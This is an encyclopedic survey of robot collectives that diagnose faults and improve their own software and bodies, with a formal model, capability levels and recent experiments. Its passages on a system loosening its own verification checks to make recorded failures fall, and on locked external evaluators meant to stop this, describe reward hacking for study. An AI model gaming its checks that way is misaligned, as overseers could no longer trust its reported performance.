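# Self-upgrading robot collectives

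## What a self-upgrading robot collective is

A self-upgrading robot collective is a group of robots that works out what it lacks, designs changes to its own software and bodies, makes those changes and keeps the ones that help. Laboratories have built parts of such a collective, but nobody has built a complete one. Combining the parts is of interest because the group's abilities could grow quickly without human direction if each round of upgrading also made the next round better.

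The upgrading loop is a repeated cycle of five stages. The collective detects a need, which may be a broken part, a missing skill, or a job that its current bodies or supplies cannot do. It generates designs, which are changes to software or hardware that might meet the need. Then it builds or installs one, tests it, and keeps or rejects it. Machines already do much of the building. Taylor and Dorin point out in *Self-Reproducing Machines* that other machines probably made every component of a phone or a toaster.

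Need detection and design generation are the work of engineers. A robot can sort parcels all day unaided and still play no part in improving how it sorts them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how much of the engineering people still do. When a robot meets an unfamiliar failure, people mostly diagnose it or demonstrate the fix. People also design the training and make the final choice of which update to adopt.

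A hypothetical warehouse fleet illustrates the stages. Two hundred identical robots move goods from shelves to bins. Each lifts about 60 soft parcels a day, such as padded envelopes and bagged clothes, and drops 4% of them, so the fleet drops about 480 a day. The fleet could change the program that controls its grip, change the gripper, or add robots. In need detection, finding the cause of the drops is harder than counting them. A log that records only "dropped" cannot show whether the gripper closed in the wrong place or closed in the right place and slipped. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about an arm that keeps missing a grasp, and suggests that force readings might distinguish the two causes. If the parcels slip because the gripper's rubber pads have worn smooth, retraining the grip program may take weeks without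 fixing the problem.

The idea that machines might take over their own design goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. In the essay, the main machines also design low-grade robots, whose "brains" control their bodies from inside the main machines. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

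Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its lasting form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good attached the condition that people can keep the machine under control, which raises the safety question. The argument also requires that more intelligence bring a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation, a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out, as Yampolskiy (2015) reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. The argument covers only design. A better gripper design has no effect until the gripper is built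 and tested, and those stages may well determine how fast robots can improve.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A warehouse robot that feels a parcel slipping and tightens its grip has adjusted within a task, but it handles the next parcel exactly as it handled the last one. Luo and colleagues give the example of Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method in which a robot infers present conditions from its recent history and retains nothing. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such adjustments from upgrades by timescale. The robot acts over milliseconds to seconds with its make-up fixed, and upgrades only over hours to months, when updates take effect.

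Self-improvement means that a system gets better at its tasks through changes that it made and kept itself. For example, a robot fleet might retrain its grip program on its own recorded lifts, reduce its drop rate from 4% to 3%, and keep it there. Researchers disagree about how much human help the word "itself" allows. Nguyen and colleagues require a lasting change that comes from the robot's experience, which can include human feedback, and that the robot has some means of initiating. Zhou and colleagues do not count improvement as autonomous if the lasting changes depend on people correcting or labelling along the way, so the same robot could meet one definition but not the other.

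Recursive self-improvement also requires the system to improve the procedure that produces the changes, so that later changes are better. Suppose the fleet finds that its retraining focuses mostly on hard boxes, which it already lifts well, and rewrites the rule that picks which lifts to learn from. If the next retraining then achieves more than it would have under the old rule, the gain is recursive. Adding resources alone does not qualify. In Yampolskiy's example, a computer system that buys more memory of the type it already has runs better but is no better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) draws the same distinctions, dividing the field into local improvement, persistent adaptation and recursive development.

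Self-replication produces copies, which need not be better than the original. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, record a working definition from a robotics group at Johns Hopkins University, by which a robot replicates when it assembles an exact copy of itself from passive components. If the warehouse fleet built 200 more identical robots, it would lift 24,000 soft parcels a day instead of 12,000, but it would also drop 960 instead of 480, so the drop rate would still be 4%. Replication increases the number of robots, from one to two to four to eight, and the useful measure is the doubling time, which is how long the population takes to double.

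Machines can both copy themselves and improve. Sipper (1998), in *Self-Replication*, uses "replication" only for exact duplication and "reproduction" for copying with variation, which evolution can act on. Taylor and Dorin divide self-copying machines into those that copy themselves faithfully, those that also evolve, and those that also manufacture goods to order. They note that engineers who work on the manufacturing kind usually treat evolution as a danger to design out, although John von Neumann's founding theory covered machines that both evolved and manufactured. A self-upgrading collective would deliberately combine the two abilities again.

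### A formal model of one generation and the next

Zhou and colleagues offer the most exact account so far of what has to change, and what has to stay fixed, for any of these claims to hold. They write the state of a robot system after $k$ rounds as a generation with four parts:

$$S_k = (\Theta_k, H_k, \Phi_k, D_k)$$

$\Theta$ is the weights of the learned models the robot uses at work. Those models include its policy, which turns what the robot senses into what it does. $H$ is the harness, everything around those models that the robot uses at work: instructions, memory, skills, tools and controller code. $\Phi$ is the improvement procedure, which proposes, trains and judges lasting changes. $D$ is the store of experience, including the record of past upgrades and their results.

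The improvement procedure itself has three parts. One adapts the harness, one trains the weights, and one verifies each candidate and decides whether to keep it. In each round the robots work and their records go into the store. The procedure then takes the enlarged store and the present weights, harness and procedure, and turns them into their successors:

$$\Phi_k:\ (D_{k+1}, \Theta_k, H_k, \Phi_k) \longmapsto (\Theta_{k+1}, H_{k+1}, \Phi_{k+1})$$

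The model allows recursion because $\Phi$ appears among its own inputs and outputs. In the warehouse, a day's lifts go into $D$. The adapting part might write a new rule into the harness, such as "approach bagged clothes from above", while the training part adjusts the policy. The verifying part tests both candidates on some parcels and keeps what works. On another day, the procedure might change one of its own parts.

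An improvement procedure that can rewrite the verifying part can also loosen its checks. Suppose the verifying part counts a lift as a success when the gripper's sensor reports contact over the bin. If the procedure loosens that check, recorded drops will fall while the robots keep dropping parcels. Zhou and colleagues therefore place an evaluator, $E$, outside the system. $E$ is a held-out test, a set of tasks with a scoring criterion that the procedure cannot read or train on. The procedure also cannot modify $E$ or the safety rules. $E$ scores each generation and is used to judge any change to the verifying part. If the system repeatedly uses $E$'s results to choose among candidates, it will slowly fit itself to $E$, so Zhou and colleagues ask for fresh tests or a statistical correction in that case.

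Physical self-improvement has three conditions. The procedure must make at least one lasting change to the weights or harness, with no person writing into the system. The gain must come from what happened when the robot acted, in the world or in a physics simulator, so changes based only on a learned model's predictions do not count. The final generation must also beat the initial one on $E$. For physical recursive self-improvement, the procedure must also be able to change itself, and each revised procedure must pass a matched comparison. In this comparison, the old and new procedures get the same starting generation, experience and budget, and the new one must produce the better system across tasks.

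This claim does not imply that progress speeds up, which matters for whether a collective would take off. Suppose, ignoring the demand for gains across tasks, that the old procedure cuts a 4% drop rate to 3% in a week, and that the new one would cut it to 2.5% from the same start. The new procedure is better, but in the actual warehouse it starts from 3%, after the easy fixes have been made, and may get only to 2.4%. The weekly gain would then shrink from 1 percentage point to 0.6, even though the procedure improved. Yampolskiy sets the bar much higher and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for systems whose improvements become more substantial over time. He also describes how recursive gains can run out. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might, when applied to itself, gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and soon nothing.

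Luo and colleagues are also stricter than Zhou and colleagues in that they want to know why a revised procedure is better. An improver (their word for whatever revises the learning procedure, which may be a person) could have succeeded through luck or because it was cleverly designed. So they ask for two experiments. In the first, the improver tackles new failures with and without the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs, and must do better with it. In the second, the improver revises itself with and without that knowledge. The version revised with the knowledge must outperform both the version revised without it and the original improver.

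### Levels L0 to L5

Zhou and colleagues define a scale from no self-improvement to full recursive self-improvement. A system's place on the scale depends on whether it changes only its working parts or also its improvement procedure, and on whether it gets better at the same task or at different ones.

| Level | What the system changes lastingly, by itself | Where the gain shows | In the invented warehouse |
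|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, or only with people correcting or labelling | Does not apply | Staff label each failed lift and the fleet retrains on the labels |
| L1 | Weights or harness | Same task | The fleet retrains on its own lifts and drops fewer soft parcels |
| L2 | Improvement procedure as well | Same task | The fleet rewrites its rule for choosing training lifts and drops fewer soft parcels |
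| L3 | Weights or harness | Different tasks | Skills from soft parcels also help when a robot must first open a closed bin |
| L4 | Improvement procedure as well | Different tasks | Retraining under the new rule also helps with closed bins |
| L5 | As L4, with each new procedure beating the last from an equal start | Different tasks, under an independent evaluator | Outside testers run the old and new procedures side by side, and the new one wins each time |

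Zhou and colleagues use a stricter definition than everyday usage, in which two tasks are different only if they require different sequences of skills. Taking a cup from a table and taking one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, but taking a cup from inside a closed cabinet is a different one because the robot must open the door first. They applied this definition to the test protocols of seven published systems and found that five did not establish a gain across tasks.

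The levels grade how a robot improves, not how capable it is. A clumsy robot that taught itself a single trick is at L1, above a superb one that learned everything from human corrections, which is at L0. A physics simulator counts as physical grounding, so a high level doesn't prove that anything worked on real hardware. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues concluded that nothing in the literature they surveyed met their definition of physical recursive self-improvement. The same month, Luo and colleagues found that the physical studies had not yet isolated a gain due to recursion. A month later, *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) applied the definitions and levels to a working system.

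$S_k$ does not represent the robot's body. The model covers software and learning, and Luo and colleagues also exclude the automatic design of bodies. Nguyen and colleagues come closer to including the body. They describe a humanoid robot in five parts (policy, perception, memory, workflow and body), each with its own update operation. But the body entry is the software's record of the hardware, such as its calibration, its shape and the condition of its sensors and motors. It is updated mainly to keep that record accurate as parts wear out, break or get replaced.

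A collective that redesigns itself also needs entries for the body designs in service, the equipment and materials used to make them, and the number of robots of each kind. Changes to these are harder to undo than changes to weights. The fleet can restore last week's grip program in minutes, but not the metal it cut for 200 bad grippers or a parcel that one of them crushed.

### AutoFac, a proposal that joins the stages

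*AutoFac* (Nitschke and Howard, 2021) sketches a system with all of those entries. It is meant for places that people cannot easily reach and where nobody knows in advance what kind of robot will work, such as the deep sea, an asteroid or another planet. An automatic factory arrives with a starting stock of materials and a mission from its users. Its sensors take initial readings of the surroundings, which are fed into a physics simulator. There, an evolutionary algorithm scores many candidate robots, keeps the better ones and recombines them. It searches for the body and its controller together, which is called co-design. The factory then builds the best robots and sends them out.

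The information the robots bring back is used to correct the simulator, which should narrow the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a design's performance in simulation and in the world. It also reveals features of the environment, such as materials worth fetching and terrain that the current designs can't handle. AutoFac combines this information with the mission's needs, picks an intermediate task that would bring the goal closer, and derives a scoring rule for the next round of evolution. Robots return when they finish a task or wear out, and the factory breaks them down and reuses the material in their successors. In one illustration, an old exploration rover becomes a robot for geological analysis. The cycle would run for years, with walking and flying robots evolving at their own pace.

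Such a system would aim for a high level on the scale of Zhou and colleagues. Refitting a simulator by a fixed recipe just applies the existing procedure, but writing new scoring rules from experience changes what the procedure selects for, which is arguably a change to the procedure itself. A proposal can't show whether later designs would improve faster as a result.

Nitschke and Howard argue that experiments had already demonstrated the prerequisite technologies, which is plausible for the separate parts. By 2021 researchers had evolved the bodies of physical robots, made machines that fold themselves into shape, and programmed a thousand small robots to assemble into patterns. Other teams had built termite-inspired robots that construct things together and walking robots that learn to cope with damage. But no complete self-upgrading collective existed. Nitschke and Howard concede that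 "significant advances are required" before such robots could travel robustly, or combine printed, folding and conventional parts so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Printable batteries, circuits and sensors were still in development.

The proposal gives no figures for closure (the share of its own parts and materials that a collective can make without outside supply) or for the energy or time each generation would take. Nitschke and Howard speak of self-replicating colonies, but in the cycle they describe, a factory makes robots, and they do not explain how it would make a second factory. Without a second factory, the population can grow only as fast as the first one can make robots. People also still supply the factory and set the mission.

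### What a collective adds to a single robot

The most obvious advantage is that a collective can run many trials at once. Suppose the warehouse wants to know whether a new grip program cuts drops from 4% to 2%. By ordinary statistical standards, it needs roughly 1,140 lifts with each program, or about 2,280 in all. At 60 soft parcels a day per robot, one robot would take 38 days and 200 robots would take about a fifth of a day. More robots don't shorten tests that depend on elapsed time, so finding out whether a new rubber pad survives six months of use would still take six months.

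Members can also share what they learn. Nitschke and Howard include fleet learning, in which knowledge and model updates pass across the whole team. Good remarked in 1962 that with tight enough communication "it would be a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. Sharing spreads mistakes just as efficiently. If a fleet of 200 robots shares a faulty success check, all 200 learn the same bad habit.

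Robots in a group can specialise, and the group can keep working when some of them fail. AutoFac's fliers survey one kind of terrain while its crawlers cover another. In the warehouse, five robots could try an experimental gripper while the other 195 keep moving parcels, and if the gripper jams, another robot can remove it. A lone robot that fits itself with a faulty gripper may have no working one left to remove it with.

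A group may also be able to reproduce when none of its members can do so alone. Taylor and Dorin ask whether a large number of different machines could together build a copy of every machine in the group, and see no obvious reason in theory why they couldn't. A warehouse robot couldn't build another by itself, but one machine might mould the gripper pads, another cut the frame, a third wind the motors and a fourth assemble the parts. If the group could also make copies of these four machines, it could reproduce. If it still had to buy computer chips, its growth would depend on the companies that sold them.

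## Experiments on robots that detect their own faults and missing abilities

The upgrading loop cannot start until the collective detects what it lacks. Researchers have worked on detecting such needs for decades, mostly with single robots. They nearly always give the robot a reference for how things should go, and the robot checks for departures from it. The reference might be the robot's undamaged body, its neighbours' behaviour or a set of successful runs. Some needs are harder to detect, largely because a good reference for them is harder to find.

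| Need | Example in the warehouse | Signal that reveals it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken part | A finger motor seizes | The robot's motion stops matching its prediction | The sensors may be at fault instead |
| A missing skill | Rolled posters arrive for the first time | One kind of job keeps failing while the body seems sound | Robots often succeed at unfamiliar jobs |
| A body that cannot do the job | Flat fingers cannot hold round bags | Failures continue whatever program the robot runs | Failed programs do not prove that every program would fail |
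| A shortage of energy or parts | The stock of rubber pads will run out in March | Expected use exceeds expected supply | The forecast depends on future work, wear and deliveries |

Shortages come last in the table because the fleet has to predict them, which is harder than reading a battery gauge or counting spare pads. The fleet's own upgrades also change the prediction, since a new gripper might need different pads. Nearly all the experiments described here concern broken parts and missing skills, and none tests a collective that predicts its own shortages.

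### Robots that model their own bodies

A self-model is a program that predicts what a robot's sensors will register when the robot carries out a motor command. After each movement, the robot compares the prediction with the actual readings. If they differ by more than ordinary noise, something has changed. The robot then searches for a change in its body that would explain the readings, corrects the model to match, and uses it to plan its next movements.

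A robot can rarely identify a fault from one movement. For example, suppose a warehouse arm calculates that its gripper is 50 cm above the floor, but the camera measures 47 cm. Either a bent forearm or a camera that has slipped on its bracket could explain the gap. If the camera has slipped straight up or down, the error will be the same in every pose, whereas the error from a bent forearm will change direction as the arm turns. A second, well-chosen movement can therefore distinguish the two faults.

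Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson applied this idea to a four-legged robot in 2006. It had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, and it started without information about how its limbs were connected. After a random first movement, it generated 15 candidate models of its body to explain the tilt readings. It then looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, performed it, and revised the models. After 16 cycles, it used the best model to plan a way of walking. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot resumed testing and modelling, inferred that the leg had become shorter, and planned a new gait.

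In 30 repetitions, movements chosen in this way led to the correct body layout more often than the same number of random ones. Bongard told Scientific American that with something like a planetary rover, "you can't assume that this robot can perform hundreds of thousands of trials". It might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. After the damage, the robot kept the layout it had already inferred and searched only over the sizes of its limbs, so it could not have represented a seized motor.

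A robot can recover from damage without diagnosing it. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot about 13,000 gaits, generated in advance using a simulation of the intact robot. When the robot senses a drop in performance, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures the actual speed, and revises its predictions for similar gaits. It repeats this until a gait reaches 90% of the highest speed it still predicts for any of them.

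The team tested the robot with one leg shortened, one leg unpowered, one leg missing, and two legs missing. A standard hand-designed gait fell from 0.24 metres per second on the intact robot to about 0.04 on the damaged ones. The damaged robot found gaits with median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, typically after eight trials and about a minute. The drawback for a self-upgrading collective is that the robot recovers without identifying which leg failed, so no one knows to order a replacement.

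*Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that self-models can cope with very large changes to the body, whereas methods that adapt the controls directly often rely on the damaged robot still resembling its simulation. A third approach, used in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), needs no experimental movements. A legged robot walks with its normal gait after the damage, and an algorithm compares readings from a cheap motion sensor with simulations of many possible types of damage.

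Newer self-models use cameras and learn the shape of the whole body. The system in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) could detect and identify a broken motor or a changed shape, but it needed five calibrated depth cameras. Hu, Lin and Lipson needed only one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023). The camera took 12,000 small images while their robot arm moved its four joints through their range, and a neural network learned which points in space the arm occupies at any set of joint angles. They then fitted a printed bent link to the arm. The camera images no longer matched the network's predictions, which revealed the damage, and retraining on new images corrected the model.

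A self-model may miss small faults. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, report a median error of 6.4 mm when their model predicted the position of a real arm's gripper, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated model of the arm's nominal design. That is a good result, but an error of that size could easily mask a bend that moved the gripper by 3 mm. Chen and Tan also warn that a model can fit its images well and still describe the joints wrongly. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur, noise and cluttered backgrounds degraded existing systems, including their recovery from damage, although cleaning up the images restored most of the performance.

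A robot in a fleet may also have to tell its own body from several identical ones. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, taught a humanoid with 29 joints to pick itself out by matching its joint readings to the bodies in view. It chose correctly more than 99.5% of the time, both beside a person in real scenes and beside an identical robot in simulation. It then learned a three-dimensional model of its own body and used it to touch a small lamp in 44 of 50 attempts.

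The self-model depended heavily on the first step. When the researchers deliberately swapped the two bodies in a fifth of the training examples, the overlap between the model and the true body fell from 0.90 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they swapped half, it fell to 0.11. The experiment used a fixed external camera and tested reaching, planning and imitation, but not damage. In a warehouse, the same confusion could lead a robot to report its neighbour's bent arm as its own.

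### Faults that a group can detect

A robot that has lost power cannot report its own failure, but nearby robots can detect it. In 2009, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo described a scheme, inspired by fireflies, in which each robot flashes its lights in step with the robots around it. When one stops flashing, the others treat it as failed. The scheme would miss faults that don't stop the flashing, such as a worn gripper.

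A fleet can find a robot that still works, but badly, by comparing its robots with one another. Suppose each warehouse robot handles 60 soft parcels a day, and one starts dropping 12% of them while the others drop 4%. The faulty robot will drop about seven a day instead of two or three, but in a fleet of 200, about two healthy robots will also drop seven or more on any given day by chance. After a week, the faulty robot will have dropped about 50 parcels and a typical healthy one about 17, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Comparison fails when all the robots decline together. If the whole fleet received its rubber pads on the same day, the pads will wear at a similar rate and no robot will stand out, so the fleet also needs a record of its earlier performance.

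Modules that form one body can also identify its shape. Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, built cubes that each contain a small computer and exchange messages only with the cubes they touch. Every cube runs the same neural network. No cube is given its position, but repeated exchanges spread information through the structure until all the cubes classify the shape the same way. The researchers tested a plane, a guitar, a boat and a table, made of 26 to 197 cubes. In three runs of each, every cube identified the shape correctly. Classification still worked well for the plane and the boat when 15% of the cubes could not communicate. It was fragile for the guitar, because one dead cube in the neck could stop messages from passing between the two ends.

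Moreno and colleagues trained each cube to detect damage by identifying the direction in which neighbouring material was missing. The cubes were right more than 90% of the time on synthetically damaged shapes. The researchers had to give the network the exact intended shape, because a damaged table can look like an undamaged chair.

Groups can also keep working without detecting faults. ASME's *A Self-Aware Robot that Repairs Itself* describes a robot made of up to two dozen loosely joined discs that still completes tasks when some discs malfunction. This tolerance is useful, but it can let faults accumulate unnoticed.

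### Failure detectors for learned policies

A robot whose hardware works may still lack the skill for a job. Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) gives success rates for such policies of 80–90% on tasks seen in training and 30–60% on new ones. A robot given new tasks therefore needs to detect when it is failing.

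SAFE computes a single failure score from the policy's internal activity while the robot works. Gu and colleagues trained it on runs that people had labelled as successes or failures, then tested it on tasks outside the training set. Averaged over four simulated settings, the better version scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best earlier method and 50% for guessing. On a real arm, SAFE raised the alarm after the policy froze or an object slipped from the gripper.

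An unfamiliar scene is a poor sign that a robot will fail. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested simulated robots on closing boxes of unusual sizes, and the robots still succeeded 41% of the time. Detectors that measured how much the scene differed from earlier ones raised a false alarm on every successful attempt.

Sentinel looks for two kinds of failure in a robot's policy. One detector checks whether the policy's successive plans agree, since a failing policy often switches between incompatible movements. A policy can also fail while its plans stay consistent, so a vision-language model checks the video for signs that the task is progressing. In simulations where most failures were of this second kind, the first detector alone caught 44% of failures and the two together caught 93%. In a chair-pushing task with a real robot, the two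 together caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs.

Both systems raise an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold, which they set by conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates the threshold on successful runs. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as $n$ earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the highest scores of all $n+1$ runs. The chance that it exceeds every earlier score is therefore $1/(n+1)$. With 19 calibration runs, setting the threshold at the highest earlier score limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The chair-pushing test had ten calibration runs, so by this argument the lowest limit it could set on that chance was 1/11, about 9%.

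The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee of catching failures, which would require calibration on failed runs too. Even a modest false-alarm rate can also overwhelm a fleet. In the warehouse, a detector that caught all 480 daily drops but raised false alarms on 5% of the 11,520 good lifts would produce more false alarms (576) than true ones each day.

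The bound also no longer holds when conditions change, which is when a fleet is likely to need new skills. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE on a real arm amid clutter, new objects and altered lighting. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. With one policy, SAFE scored 0.41, while declaring every run a failure would have scored 0.73. That constant guess scores well because more than half of the runs failed, and it would be useless in practice because the robot would always stop. Even so, SAFE's drop in performance is serious. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to the training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54. *FailureSpot* (2026), a newer detector that estimates when a failure began, also sets its threshold using only successful runs.

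### From "it failed" to what should change

Attribution means identifying which component should change after a failure. A dropped parcel, for example, has at least four possible causes. The grip may have been too weak, which calls for a small change to the policy. The camera may have shifted, so that the gripper closed off-centre and needs recalibration. The fingers may be too flat for a round bag, so someone must make new ones. Or the task plan may be wrong, and the robot pulled out an envelope before moving the box on top of it.

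*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the gap between detecting a failure and diagnosing its cause. Its method, MIND, breaks a policy's internal activity into named features such as "gripper near bowl" and "gripper closing next". When a gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the policy had the wrong position for the bowl or triggered the closing too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND attributes the failure to triggering too early.

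In simulation, MIND detected 99% of one policy's failures and raised false alarms on 3% of its successes. But when Ahmed and colleagues checked its written diagnoses of another policy's failures against the simulator's record, it had named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. On a real robot, it was right in three of eight. They attribute the errors to MIND's limited set of named concepts, which does not cover enough stages of the task.

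Language models can diagnose failures more accurately when they have better evidence. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) used a language model to identify the causes of failed runs from video, the robot's history and the simulator's exact record of every object's position. Three people independently labelled 30 of the runs, and their majority agreed with the model's label on 27. A physical robot has no such exact record. In *DeepInsight II* (2026), an automated diagnosis using only what the hardware could observe matched human judgement on where the fault lay in two of three failed or partly failed runs. In one run, both software modules had reported success, but the robot's estimate of its position had drifted while it moved, and the next module could not handle the error. A search for a single faulty component would have found nothing, because neither module was broken.

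The available evidence can also bias the diagnosis. *Mind2Act World* (2026) divides failures broadly into "mind" errors, such as misremembering an item, and "act" errors in carrying out a movement. For one policy with 8,470 failed runs, automatic rules could classify 38% of the failures, and attributed 45% of those to mind errors and 32% to act errors. After a language model and human reviewers classified the rest, the overall figures were 28% and 41%. The order reversed because memory errors are easier to identify from scoring records than motor faults are from video. A fleet that relied on its most convenient logs could therefore spend months improving the wrong component.

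Zhou and colleagues also note that simultaneous updates obscure each other's effects. If the warehouse changes its grip program and recalibrates its cameras in the same week, a lower drop rate will not show which change helped. A fleet is well placed to separate such effects through controlled comparisons. For example, it could swap the grippers of a robot that drops few items and one that drops many. If the drops move with the gripper, the gripper is at fault, and if they stay with the arm, the cause lies elsewhere. Swapping cannot reveal a flaw that every robot shares, such as a poor finger shape.

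### Whether a robot can tell that it needs new hardware

None of these experiments shows a robot concluding by itself that it needs new hardware. The robots with self-models detect that their bodies have changed and compensate for the damage. Moreno and colleagues' cubes come closer because they can locate missing material, but only material missing from a shape that people gave them.

Some diagnostic systems cannot trace a failure to the robot's own hardware. *F4R* (2026) describes a robot that diagnoses its failures automatically and uses the results to improve. Its diagnosis can attribute a failure to an object's pose, stiffness or friction, or to the lighting, background, camera view or clutter, but not to any part of the robot. The system would probably diagnose worn rubber pads as a friction problem and try to correct it with more training.

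Present methods could detect simple limits. A robot with an accurate self-model can calculate that a shelf is too far away or that a parcel is too wide for its gripper. A worn part can also be detected if another robot has a fresh one for comparison. It is harder to establish that the flat fingers are the problem, because every robot in the fleet has them and repeated failures at retraining don't prove that no better program exists. The most convincing evidence would be a different finger that holds the bags, but the fleet would first have to design one, at least in simulation. Detecting this kind of need therefore depends partly on design generation, the next stage of the loop.

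## Experiments on robots that rewrite their own software

Software is the easiest part of a robot to redesign, because changes to it are quick to make and undo. In three groups of experiments from 2026, language models worked out why robots were failing, wrote changes to their software, tested them and kept the ones that helped. People still prepared the tests and the equipment. Only one of the three groups of experiments directly tested whether the system also got better at improving itself, which is harder to establish.

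### Editing the harness and retraining the policy

A robot system can improve its software by editing the harness or retraining the policy. People can read a harness edit before it takes effect. Retraining alters a huge number of weights that nobody can read, but it can teach movements that are hard to put into words. Zhou and colleagues point out that the two methods also interact. If the warehouse fleet adds a routine for recovering slipping parcels, its robots will record more recoveries, and the policy can later learn from them.

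On the harness route, a system changes its improvement procedure by changing how it writes its edits. For example, it might learn to locate the faulty module before it rewrites any instructions. On the training route, the system changes how it trains, so retraining by a fixed procedure does not count. When imitating successful runs no longer improves a skill, for example, the system might switch to reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and a reward function scores the results.

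*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) classifies each component by how it is used. A learned model of how objects move is part of the working robot if the robot plans with it, but part of the improvement procedure if it generates practice data. The paper also requires separate evidence that a system revised its improvement procedure and that the revision helped. For example, a fleet that rewrites its rule for choosing which lifts to train on has changed its procedure, even if the next policy drops more parcels.

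### Agents that rewrite training code

Eureka, a system from 2023, showed how a language model could take over part of robot training. The model wrote a reward function, the system used it to train a policy for a simulated robot, and the model revised the function based on the results. The reward function is part of the improvement procedure because the robot does not use it after training. Zhou and colleagues note that Eureka developed a separate reward for each of 29 tasks and tested each policy on the task it had been trained for. The tests therefore could not show whether improving the training for one task helped with another.

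In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a broader version of this loop on real robots, where trials are far slower. They used eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a computer and a coding agent (a language model that can write and run programs).

In the first stage, people helped the agents build safety limits, a routine that resets the scene after each attempt, and a program that judges success. For a task involving zip ties, people recorded a few minutes of successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast the judging program had to be. The agent then wrote a program that uses two cameras to check whether the strap passes through the head, because a single view could give a false success. Xiao and colleagues locked these tools before the second stage so the agents could not raise their scores by loosening the checks.

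In the second stage, the agents worked without human intervention. They could read research papers, edit the training code, train a policy, run it on their robots and study the recordings. In one task, the agents had to get the robots to insert pins into 4 mm wide holes 50 times in a row. They tried dozens of ideas, but a few accounted for most of the gain. Adding a term that kept the policy close to demonstrated movements raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while tuning the amount of data in each training step added only 0.9 points.

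Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks that included pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. But they counted a task as a success if the robot completed it with up to eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot with a 40% chance of success on each attempt would reach 99% within nine attempts. In the experiment, the robot could respond to each failure before retrying, so the figure measures recovery as well as precision. Recovery is useful, but in a warehouse each failed attempt might damage a parcel.

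In the block-pushing task, the agents could at first only write code for perception and control, not train a neural network. All three coding agents that Xiao and colleagues compared solved the task this way in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the block's movements varied from trial to trial.

Adding robots made the work faster, but less than proportionately. Going from one robot to eight cut the block task from about five hours to two, and the pin task from more than 90 minutes to about 40. The agents spent more of their time reading one another's results, so each robot stood idle for longer. The amount of text the language models processed also grew faster than the number of robots.

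The agents also wrote a summary of what they had learned about training robots to insert pins. Agents that received this summary achieved a high success rate on a new task, fitting graphics processors into a motherboard. This may be an early case of experience from one round of improvement helping a later one. To measure the summary's contribution, researchers would need to compare runs with and without it from the same starting point. ENPIRE changed its training procedure on real hardware, but the language models that made the changes stayed fixed.

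### A growing library of repairs

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the harness approach. A coding agent writes programs that control a robot by calling a fixed set of functions for seeing, planning and moving. After a run, the agent can inspect what each function received and returned. In one simulated task, a robot found a radio but repeatedly failed to approach it. The record showed that the positions the robot was trying to reach were within about 20 cm of the table's edge, which the collision-avoidance software didn't allow. The agent wrote a routine that tried approaching from other directions, and the robot picked up the radio.

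ASPIRE stores repairs to a robot's program in a skill library. Each entry describes what the failure looks like, when the fix applies and how to make it. A second agent must reproduce the success before ASPIRE adds the entry. A search procedure also generates and tests varied programs, in case the agent keeps patching a poor one.

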